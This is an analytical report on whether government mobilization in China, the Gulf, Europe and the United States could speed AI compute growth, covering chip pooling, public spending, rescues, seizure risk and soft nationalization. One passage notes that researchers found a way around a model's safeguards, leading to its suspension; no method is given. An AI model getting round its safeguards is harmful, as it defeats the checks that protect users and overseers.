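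Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US export policy, shows how much depends on this effort. If the United States strictly enforces its controls, there would be 12 times as much compute in the United States as Chinese firms can use in 2027. By 2030 the gap would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. Fast growth would therefore give Chinese firms 3.4 times as much compute as slow growth, assuming the same amount of American compute. That difference equals 13 months of growth if compute triples each year, or 21 months if it doubles.

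Some of that gain would come without the Chinese state. The export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who can no longer choose Nvidia, and Alibaba is paying for its own chip division, T-Head. But private investors had little reason to fund a Chinese competitor to ASML while ASML's machines were for sale, and few would wait so many years for a return now. The state is most likely to add AI resources in lithography, by spending money and coordinating companies that would otherwise develop the same machines separately. Most of the extra chips would arrive near the end of the decade.

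### Could China gain more than the United States by pooling?

*AI 2027* assumes that China would be the first to try pooling its AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and the United States 75%, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. China's chips were spread among many companies, and DeepSeek, then its best-known AI developer, had barely 1% of the world total. In the scenario, China sends all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles in during 2026 to one enormous site, the Centralized Development Zone. By the end of that year, the site has 10% of the world's AI compute.

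If the world's compute triples in a year, two thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new. A country that gets 15% of the new chips and puts them all in one place will therefore have 10% of the world's total there, without moving any old ones. But if China did this, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would get no new chips for a year.

The time gained depends on which company the project replaces. DeepSeek was not China's largest owner of chips. ByteDance, which accounts for about half of the large companies' planned spending, might have several percent of the world's compute.

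| Leading company's share before pooling | Multiple if its share rises to 10% | Months gained at 3× yearly growth | Months gained at 4× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (DeepSeek) | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| 3% | 3.3 | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 2 | 8 | 6 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, a Chinese merger that started from DeepSeek's compute would gain the equivalent of 20 months of growth, while OpenAI would gain 13 months if it were given half of the world's compute. A merger that started from a company with 5% of the world's compute would gain less than half as much as OpenAI. Even if the merger succeeded, the Chinese project would have only 10% of the world's compute, slightly less than the estimated 11% that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 without a government merger.

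China may no longer have enough compute for the plan. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, Rhodium's sixfold gap before strict enforcement implies that China has about 12%, and a 12-fold gap implies 6%. With 6%, China's government could not reach 10% even if it took every chip in the country. If it pooled two thirds of China's compute, as in the scenario, the project would have 4% of the world's total. A company that started with 1% would then gain the equivalent of 12 months of growth, assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

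No project like the Centralized Development Zone was visible by early December 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance still buy their own chips and train competing models. In November, Alibaba and Tencent each told investors how they would cope with the US rule, and neither described handing compute to a national project. A secret site remains possible, but one with 10% of the world's compute would need about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than China could easily spare from its visible chip supply.

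The Chinese government may not want such a project. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to apply AI widely, in manufacturing, health care and public services, rather than to achieve AGI. National plans such as the "AI Plus" initiative fit that goal. Some companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, do aim for AGI, though The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* calls this ambition rare among Chinese firms. The government could change its goal quickly if it came to believe AGI was close, but it would be starting with an industry organized for other purposes.

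### What has China's state-backed construction produced?

So far, public policy in China has spread compute across many data centers. By mid-2024 the country had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). The report identified more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). If that figure uses the usual 16-bit measure, it equals about 750,000 H100s, less than half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

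Local governments had reasons to build computing centers whether or not there was demand for them. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* explains that the central government endorsed building somewhat ahead of demand, and that subsidies encouraged more than 30 cities to join in. Many of the sites in western China handle ordinary computing and storage. Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle, a figure *MIT Technology Review* repeated. In November 2026, a Communist Party publication was still warning about data centers without enough demand, according to Radar Digital.

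There is a severe shortage despite the idle sites. According to GMT Eight, Wu said in May 2026 that nearly all of Alibaba's server cards were in use. A half-empty hall in a distant province is little help to a company that wants tens of thousands of identical chips in one place, especially if the hall contains several kinds of older domestic chip. The blogger kdwalmsley argues in *"Experts" wrong again* that Asian start-ups now rent the excess capacity. That may be true of everyday AI services, but the post gives no figures for how much they rent.

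Beijing could cheaply get more from chips it has already paid for by connecting these sites and selling their spare computing time through one market. This would help more with running models than with training them. The Chinese state has supplied money and sites for data centers, but its coordination has mostly worked against concentrating computing capacity.

### Whose money is the Gulf's?

The Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) can pay for almost anything a private investor would, so these states are not constrained by a lack of private capital. Much of that money is already counted in the American baseline. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was one of the first four equity investors in Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. When those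 companies rent or buy compute, the spending counts as private, although a government supplied part of the money.

A forecast that adds Gulf money to private AI spending would therefore count some of that money twice. Some large deals also don't pay for new capacity. In October 2025, MGX joined BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and others in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. The purchase itself only changed who owned the company's sites, though the new owners may expand them faster.

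At home, Gulf governments can supply land, electricity and permits quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how soon a site gets power matters more to a project's returns than energy costs or tax incentives, which favors a country where one authority can decide on all three. Abu Dhabi has planned a five-gigawatt campus, with the first gigawatt for OpenAI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* leaves open whether constraints in the United States will push a meaningful share of construction abroad. If they do, Gulf sites could put chips to use sooner.

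The US government still decides how many chips the Gulf states receive. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Even if each chip equals three H100s, the two approvals total at most 210,000 H100-equivalents, under 1% of a year's worldwide purchases. While chips are scarcer than power, most of these would otherwise have gone to another buyer. The Gulf states supply both money and coordination, but most of the money is already in the baseline, and the coordination will matter more once power is scarcer than chips.

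### How large are Europe's public programs?

European governments provide the clearest examples of public computing, because they buy machines for researchers and start-ups instead of investing in companies. The European Union's supercomputing program, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and costs about €500 million including six years of operation. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips.

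| European program | Approximate cost in dollars | Equivalent time at Amazon's planned 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | $0.6 billion | 1 day |
| EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | $8 billion | 2 weeks |
| AI gigafactory fund | $23 billion | 5 to 6 weeks |

The same sums are larger relative to Europe's supply. The AI Futures Project estimated that countries outside the United States and China have 10% of the world's advanced chips, which would be about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Five gigafactories with a total of 500,000 current chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, would add 1.25 million. That is a quarter of those countries' supply and about 2% of the world's.

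Some of this compute would probably be additional for Europe. A university group that gets time on JUPITER could rarely have rented 10,000 chips, and a start-up with a public machine nearby might attract investors who would otherwise have turned it down. But companies are expected to pay for much of each gigafactory site, so part of the fund's money may go to data centers that they would have built anyway. Worldwide, European purchases mostly make other buyers wait longer for chips instead of adding to total compute.

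Europe's governments therefore supply money, but too little to change the pace of AI development worldwide. They have done less of the coordination that Carnegie's finding supports. Speeding up a grid connection would cost a government little and could allow private sites larger than JUPITER to open sooner. JUPITER's 24,000 chips are 1.4% of the number OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

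## What if private investment falls?

American public money would add more AI compute if American companies cut their own spending. While companies are buying every chip on sale, a large public order mostly raises prices, but in a slump it could pay for chips that nobody else wanted. The JUPITER supercomputer probably adds compute for European universities for a similar reason, since few of them could have rented so much privately.

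### Can companies keep paying?

Until this year, hyperscalers mostly paid for data centers with cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, the combined operating cash flow (cash generated before investment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 23% a year, while their capital spending has grown about 70%. If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

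Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. The table compares the third-quarter results that 王 reported with the dates when each company's free cash flow would reach zero under Epoch AI's trends.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Zero on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
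| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than the trend implied, although one quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet's, for example, were reduced by a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Over the past twelve months the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, but Fitzgerald calculates that this was 70% less than a year earlier.

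These companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life. Meta also has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026). But further growth now depends on investors, who are getting nervous. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results and Alphabet's fell more than 12%. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicts negative free cash flow at six large spenders in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes that growth in capital spending will slow from 2028.

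The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023 (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Seven technology companies also have about $3 trillion of commitments that their balance sheets don't show as debt (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). More than $1 trillion of that is leases that haven't started, and the rest is guarantees and contracts. Much of the money is due over many years, so the total isn't comparable with $3 trillion borrowed today.

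Oracle looks the most stretched. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB in July and forecast that the company would spend nearly $42 billion more than it generates in the financial year ending in May 2027, PPC Land reported. Across the industry, S&P Global sees less financial danger so far than in the dot-com boom, although the biggest spenders' cash reserves are shrinking, according to CFO Dive. The Federal Reserve compares the data center boom with the broadband boom of the dot-com years. US telecom companies cut capital spending by roughly half in the three years after 2000.

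### Is AI revenue still growing?

Customers are still buying much more computing. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, 73% more than a year earlier.

Those contracts depend on customers' ability to pay, and OpenAI is one of the largest customers. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. The report contributed to a 12% one-day fall in the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. But a person familiar with OpenAI's finances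 told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover nearly three years of losses at this year's rate.

Investors have not turned away from AI developers in general. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Its shares were trading 45% above the offering price in early December. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic or Google, serving them still requires chips, so trouble at one developer need not reduce total investment.

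A large fall in 2027 looks unlikely because Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend more, and contracts such as Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments would slow any cuts. The risk is greater from 2028, when companies will have relied on outside money for longer and will need much more revenue to justify what they have built.

### Growth could slow even without a slump

Epoch AI argues that the leading laboratories can't keep increasing their compute fourfold a year for long, even if investors stay enthusiastic. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total compute.

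To keep total compute growing fourfold a year, chipmakers would eventually have to sell four times as much compute each year as the year before. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, capital spending must grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). If a dollar buys 60% more, as seems to have happened in 2025, spending must grow 2.5-fold. Epoch AI therefore concludes that spending would have to more than double annually.

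Even at the lower factor, spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.5 trillion in 2028 and $6.3 trillion in 2029, almost a fifth of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A government couldn't fill the gap for long either. An Apollo-sized budget of $265 billion would cover less than a fifth of the extra $1.5 trillion needed in 2028.

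### What would a 40% fall look like?

If companies reached the $1.5 trillion a year that TrendForce forecasts for 2027 and then cut their spending by 40%, they would still spend $900 billion a year, only slightly less than in 2026. The $600 billion annual drop would equal about 1.8% of US GDP, more than twice Apollo's peak share, and about two thirds of the roughly $900 billion the United States spent on national defense in fiscal 2025.

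Congress has approved emergency programs of this size before. In 2008 it authorized $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which rescued banks and carmakers. The Treasury paid out about $440 billion and recovered most of it. In 2020 and 2021 the government lent small businesses about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program. But both responded to crises that threatened the whole economy, and an AI slump might last several years.

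The government might not need to spend the full $600 billion, because prices would probably fall too. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion because memory had become more expensive, Fitzgerald reported, so the increase did not add capacity. If memory makes up 47% of cloud companies' capital spending, as TrendForce estimates, halving its price would cut the cost of the same equipment by nearly a quarter.

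The table assumes that factories could still produce as much as in the boom and that everything companies buy falls in price equally.

| Fall in prices | Companies' purchases, if the boom year is 100 | Capacity left unsold | Cost of buying the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | $600 billion |
| 10% | 67 | 33 | $450 billion |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | $225 billion |
| 40% | 100 | 0 | $0 |

If chip prices fell by 40%, companies could buy as many chips as before with 40% less money. Spending would fall by $600 billion, but there would be no shortfall in chips for the government to make up. A program sized to replace the lost spending could therefore be far too large.

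Each dollar of an Apollo-sized budget would add at least three times as many chips in a slump as in a boom. In the boom, adding $265 billion of government money to $1.5 trillion of private spending would raise chip output by about 6% if the supply elasticity were 0.5, and by only 2% if it were 0.17, the value implied by memory prices. In the slump, the same budget would add chips equal to 18% of the boom year's output if prices stayed the same. If prices fell by a quarter, it could buy the entire unsold 20% and have $40 billion left. The government would also take few chips from companies in the slump, because factories would have spare capacity.

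The gain in time is also larger in the slump, because the government's $265 billion would add more chips to a total that was growing more slowly. If a full year of purchases would have doubled the world's compute, the government's spending would put the world one to two weeks ahead during the boom and two to three months ahead in the slump.

But that lead is relative to a slump without state mobilization. Mobilization would at best return compute to the level it would have reached had the boom continued, so AI would not arrive sooner than predicted by a forecast that assumes continued private growth.

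The government's chips would add less to the total supply if it rented them to companies cheaply, because companies might then buy even fewer of their own. A delay in ordering would also reduce what the government could add. SK Hynix equips its new cleanrooms as demand requires, so a long slump would stop memory capacity from growing, and if the government took two years to place its orders, fewer factories would be ready to fill them.

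### What kind of support would work?

The best government response depends on why companies stopped spending. If customers still want computing but frightened lenders won't finance data centers, the government could make loans itself. It could also guarantee private loans, which costs less at first. If borrowers default on a tenth of $100 billion in guaranteed loans and lenders recover half of that tenth, the government pays $5 billion. A severe slump could make many more borrowers default at once.

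Loans don't help much if the customers have disappeared. A company with half-empty data centers has no reason to borrow for another one, however low the interest rate. In that case the government would have to become a customer, by buying chips or paying for computing time in advance. It would also need a good use for the compute.

Having the government buy new shares suits a company that already has too much debt, because the company doesn't have to repay the money. Taxpayers would share in the gains if the company recovered and in the losses if it failed.

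### Stakes in companies, and what they pay for

The US government is already buying shares, mostly outside the AI laboratories. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government held stakes in 40 companies in industries such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Klaassen argues that the government is trying to gain control of the companies, not rescue them, and that it has no plan for selling the shares. That could itself discourage private investors.

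Government investments are small compared with a slump in AI spending. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counted 30 announced by July, worth $26.7 billion in total. That is less than a twentieth of the $600 billion gap, and the chipmaker Intel accounts for a third of the $26.7 billion.

On June 5 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar case (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI proposed giving the government 5% of the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same. Altman said the purpose was to let Americans share in AI's profits.

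Giving the government shares in an AI company doesn't provide the company with money for chips. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its public offering, a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion. If existing shareholders gave that stake to the government, they would transfer wealth to the public, but Anthropic's budget would stay the same. Its budget would also stay the same if the government bought the shares from them, because the shareholders would receive the money.

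If Anthropic instead sold the government $75 billion of new shares for cash, the company could buy about 2.5 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents at 2026 costs. But private investors had just invested $81 billion in Anthropic, so a government purchase in November 2026 would probably have replaced a private one.

It is less clear whether OpenAI needs public capital. On the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast in July, Rebecca Patterson said that OpenAI had plenty of access to capital, while Sebastian Mallaby doubted that its finances were so strong. OpenAI's trouble completing a $20 billion funding round supports Mallaby's doubts. But with $130 billion reportedly available, OpenAI could keep buying compute without public capital for now.

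### The case against a rescue

A slump should end some projects. A half-built data center with no customers may tie up a grid connection, transformers and electricians that a better project could use. If the government keeps paying the developer's bills, it protects the developer's shareholders and delays the better project.

Chips remain usable after their owner goes bankrupt. Another owner can buy them cheaply and keep them running, much as new owners took over fiber-optic networks after the telecom crash. Rescuing an existing owner therefore adds less compute than ordering new chips. But delay matters more with chips than with fiber, which lasts for decades. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years, so a data center switched off for a year during a court case would lose about a sixth of its servers' useful life.

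If lenders expect a government rescue, developers can also borrow too much years before any slump. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion for a data center and sees a 20% chance of a slump in which it would recover only $4 billion. Ignoring its other costs, it has to charge 15% interest to break even. If it sees a 50% chance that the government would repay its $10 billion in a slump, it can charge 7.5%. More developers will then borrow, including some whose projects would not have been worth building at 15%. While chip factories are sold out, much of the extra borrowing will only raise prices and leave more debt to rescue later.

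The government would find it hard to promise credibly that it won't step in. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers and related borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Pension funds and insurers could lose money too. But repaying these lenders would add compute only if they then financed data centers that they would otherwise have refused to fund.

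A government that wanted the compute without rescuing investors could let any company bid for contracts to supply it. The government would pay the lowest bidder for chips that were actually running, and shareholders and lenders in failed projects would still take their losses.

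## Could state control reduce what private actors supply?

A company that offers the government cheap compute expects to keep its data centers and its profits. If it fears losing them, it may not build. The net effect of mobilization is what the state adds minus the private investment its involvement deters. If companies would otherwise spend $1.5 trillion in 2027 and fear of state control makes them spend 18% less, the $270 billion drop would cancel out an Apollo-sized public budget of $265 billion.

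### What does fear of seizure do to investment?

Suppose an investor needs to get back $110 next year for every $100 invested today. If there is a 10% chance that the government seizes the asset and pays nothing, the project has to return about $122 when it isn't seized ($110 ÷ 0.9). If the government would pay $50, the project has to return about $117. If it would pay the full $110, the project still only has to return $110. So investors care about both how likely a seizure is and how far the compensation would fall short of the return they need.

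The risk of seizure discourages private investment most in assets that take decades to pay off. If the chance of seizure is 5% each year, an owner has a 74% chance of keeping servers for their full six-year life, but only a 21% chance of keeping a gas plant for its full 30 years.

Much of the economic evidence comes from natural resources. In 2000 Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon used countries' investment rates and political conditions to estimate how secure ownership was. They found that countries with less secure ownership tended to extract oil more slowly, because wells require a large investment before they earn anything. In 2007 Venezuela demanded majority control of foreign oil projects, and ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left. The country's oil output later collapsed, but mismanagement, low oil prices and US sanctions also contributed.

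American owners have better legal protection. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for seized property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without approval from Congress. But *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a possible gap. Two special Anthropic shares will together control the company. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes. Neither carries a claim on the company's economic value, so the government might seize just those two shares and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic was then hoping to go public. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares but have little say in how the government ran the company.

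Porcaro calls this a fairly novel approach that a court might reject. Investors don't seem to have worried much, since Anthropic's record share sale went ahead that month and the price then rose.

A cap on returns can also deter investors, because AI developers offer a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose a $10 billion investment has a 10% chance of becoming worth $150 billion and is otherwise lost. If the government caps the payout at $80 billion, the expected value falls from $15 billion to $8 billion, which is less than the amount invested. OpenAI's history suggests that investors take such limits seriously. The company used to cap investors' returns. When SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round in 2025, the total could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The restructuring also changed who controlled the company, so the cap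 was only part of what investors wanted to change.

For now, the chip shortage would limit the effect of any pullback by private investors. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, an 18% fall in spending reduces chip output by only about 6%, because chip prices fall too.

### Would the researchers stay?

Very strict security could drive researchers away. AI Futures Project forecasters expect that if a government isolated researchers on a military base and banned their phones, many would quit and progress would slow.

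In the group's own model, progress scales roughly with the number of researchers raised to the power 0.47. If 20% of a project's researchers quit, progress would slow by 10%, and the project would lose 1.2 months a year. If half quit, progress would slow by 28%, and the project would lose 3.3 months a year. The real loss could be larger, because the best researchers have the most offers from elsewhere. Researchers who join another laboratory still contribute to AI, but only if the government has left that laboratory enough chips.

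Researchers receive much of their pay in company stock, so a seizure that wiped out the stock's value would cut their pay even if their salaries stayed the same. The government could afford to make up the difference for a few hundred people, but it would have to do so before they left.

Secrecy also slows the people who stay, because they may have to work in secure rooms and stop discussing ideas with colleagues on other teams. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for research on how much secure rooms slow government projects. Leading physicists did accept isolation at Los Alamos for the Manhattan Project, but they were working during a world war, and no private company was offering them millions of dollars to build the same thing.

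### How much time would a merger cost?

In April 2023, Google announced it would merge its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. The combined group released its first Gemini models that December, and the most capable version reached the public in February 2024. So a laboratory can still produce a major model after a merger, but nobody can tell whether the two groups would have produced a comparable model sooner if they had stayed apart.

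It was also an easy case, because both groups already belonged to the same company and could use its TPU chips. A government merging OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would have to combine competitors with different software, chips, pay and safety policies.

Suppose a merger gives a project 12 months' worth of compute growth but halves its research output for six months. The project loses about three months of work, so it ends up about nine months ahead. The table applies the same calculation to the gains from pooling at the end of 2025, assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

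| What the government merges | Months gained from compute | Net gain if output halves for 3 months | Net gain if output halves for 6 months | Net gain if output halves for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 |
| The five best-supplied developers | 11 | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Half of the world's compute | 13 | 11.5 | 10 | 7 |

The calculations treat a month of compute growth and a month of research as equal, which is only roughly right. The loss may be smaller than calculated, because training runs can continue while managers reorganize the staff. But merging five laboratories would probably cause a longer disruption than merging two.

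A permanent loss of staff does more damage over time. The project with half of the world's compute starts 13 months ahead, but after three years its lead from compute shrinks to six months. If the merger delayed it by three months and the departure of 20% of its researchers slowed it by another 1.2 months a year, it would have lost 6.6 months by then, enough to cancel the whole lead.

### What happened after the government acted against Anthropic?

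Two federal actions in 2026 offer a partial test, although neither was a takeover. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a ban on business with Anthropic for military contractors and the firms they work with, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

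Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). A lawyer for the company said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*). Both were trying to persuade a judge to act quickly, so they had reason to stress the harm. The dispute also worried other companies. Figma, a design software company that uses Claude in products for federal agencies, warned that it might lose government sales (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026).

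Investment in Anthropic did not visibly fall. The company was worth $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In late May, three months after Hegseth's order, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). By then Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. Even if the dispute had cost it $5 billion in sales, it would have had little need to buy fewer chips.

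These figures don't rule out harm from the designation. Some of the rise in value may have come before February 27, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. Investors may also have expected the company to win in court. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

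The government's next action directly stopped people from using a product. Anthropic released its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users got it back the next day, after 19 days without it.

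The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This could have slowed research as well as sales, because laboratories increasingly use their best models to write code and run experiments. But even if the order had stopped all research at Anthropic, which it did not, the company would have lost less than three weeks of research. The larger risk is that companies begin to expect such orders. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new model releases.

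Investors again seemed to accept the risk. On June 1, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which Bloomberg thought might happen as soon as the fall. The company completed the sale in November, after its prospectus warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

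The effect on staffing is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have published figures on how many researchers left Anthropic or turned down its job offers over either action.

**Access before release.** When the models returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials can test such a model and its safeguards before its public release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, which takes some chips away from its other work. Companies rarely announce release dates far in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether testing has delayed any releases. A delay would slow sales more than research, since a company can usually use its model internally while officials test it.

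### Would the government take over whole companies?

In 2024 Cheng and Katzke argued that the US government would probably pursue "soft nationalization" of the leading laboratories, gradually gaining control through separate policy tools, rather than merge them into one national project. These tools might include inspections, officials stationed inside laboratories, seats on boards, limits on customers, and approval for large training runs.

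They give three main reasons. Policymakers would fear that a takeover would end the competition that put American companies ahead. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out, because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars and have built AI into the rest of their businesses. And the government could meet most of its security goals without taking ownership of the companies.

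One reply is that these obstacles would matter much less if the government believed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was close. The government would then find a way around the legal and economic problems, and the result would amount to nationalization. Defenders of the argument answer that a government may want control only over uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. They add that politics moves slowly, so officials would probably try the separate tools first, even if they ended with a takeover.

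Porcaro's two-share scenario weakens the point about cost, at least for Anthropic. The events of 2026 fit soft nationalization better than a single national project, because the government used a procurement ban, export controls and early access to models while the laboratories remained separate companies. But the same steps could come before a takeover.

Soft nationalization would drive away less investment than seizing companies, and it would avoid the cost of merging them. But it would also lose the benefit of a merger, because adding government inspectors and board members to a laboratory doesn't give it access to its competitors' chips.

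### When can state backing increase private investment?

State involvement can also make investment safer. Barnett and Scher suggest that a government could attract companies to a national project by offering payment, compute, data, less bureaucracy and help with security.

Help with security is the hardest of these to get elsewhere, because a company can't match a government's intelligence agencies. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a model that will earn $15 billion if its methods stay secret, but only $5 billion if a competitor steals them. With a 60% chance of theft, expected revenue is $9 billion and the project isn't worth starting. If the government cuts that chance to 30%, expected revenue rises to $12 billion and the developer goes ahead. The gain is probably small now, since companies are already investing as though theft were a tolerable risk.

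Government demand can also reassure investors, but it can disappear quickly, as Anthropic's experience shows. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and it had supported the military since June 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models. A long contract with a large cancellation penalty would reassure investors more than a friendly relationship with the government.

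### A government might choose to slow down

Control over AI development also lets a government slow it. Slowing domestic development would be simpler after a merger because fewer developers would have to agree, according to Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an eventual halt to frontier AI. A project that found its own plans too dangerous could also switch to working out how to enforce a halt.

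A government could merge the laboratories to gain time for caution. If the merged project was nine months ahead of its competitors, after allowing for the disruption of merging, it could spend six months testing its systems and still be three months ahead. AI would then arrive only three months sooner than without the merger. If the government waited longer because of a treaty or a serious accident, AI could arrive later than if the companies had stayed separate.
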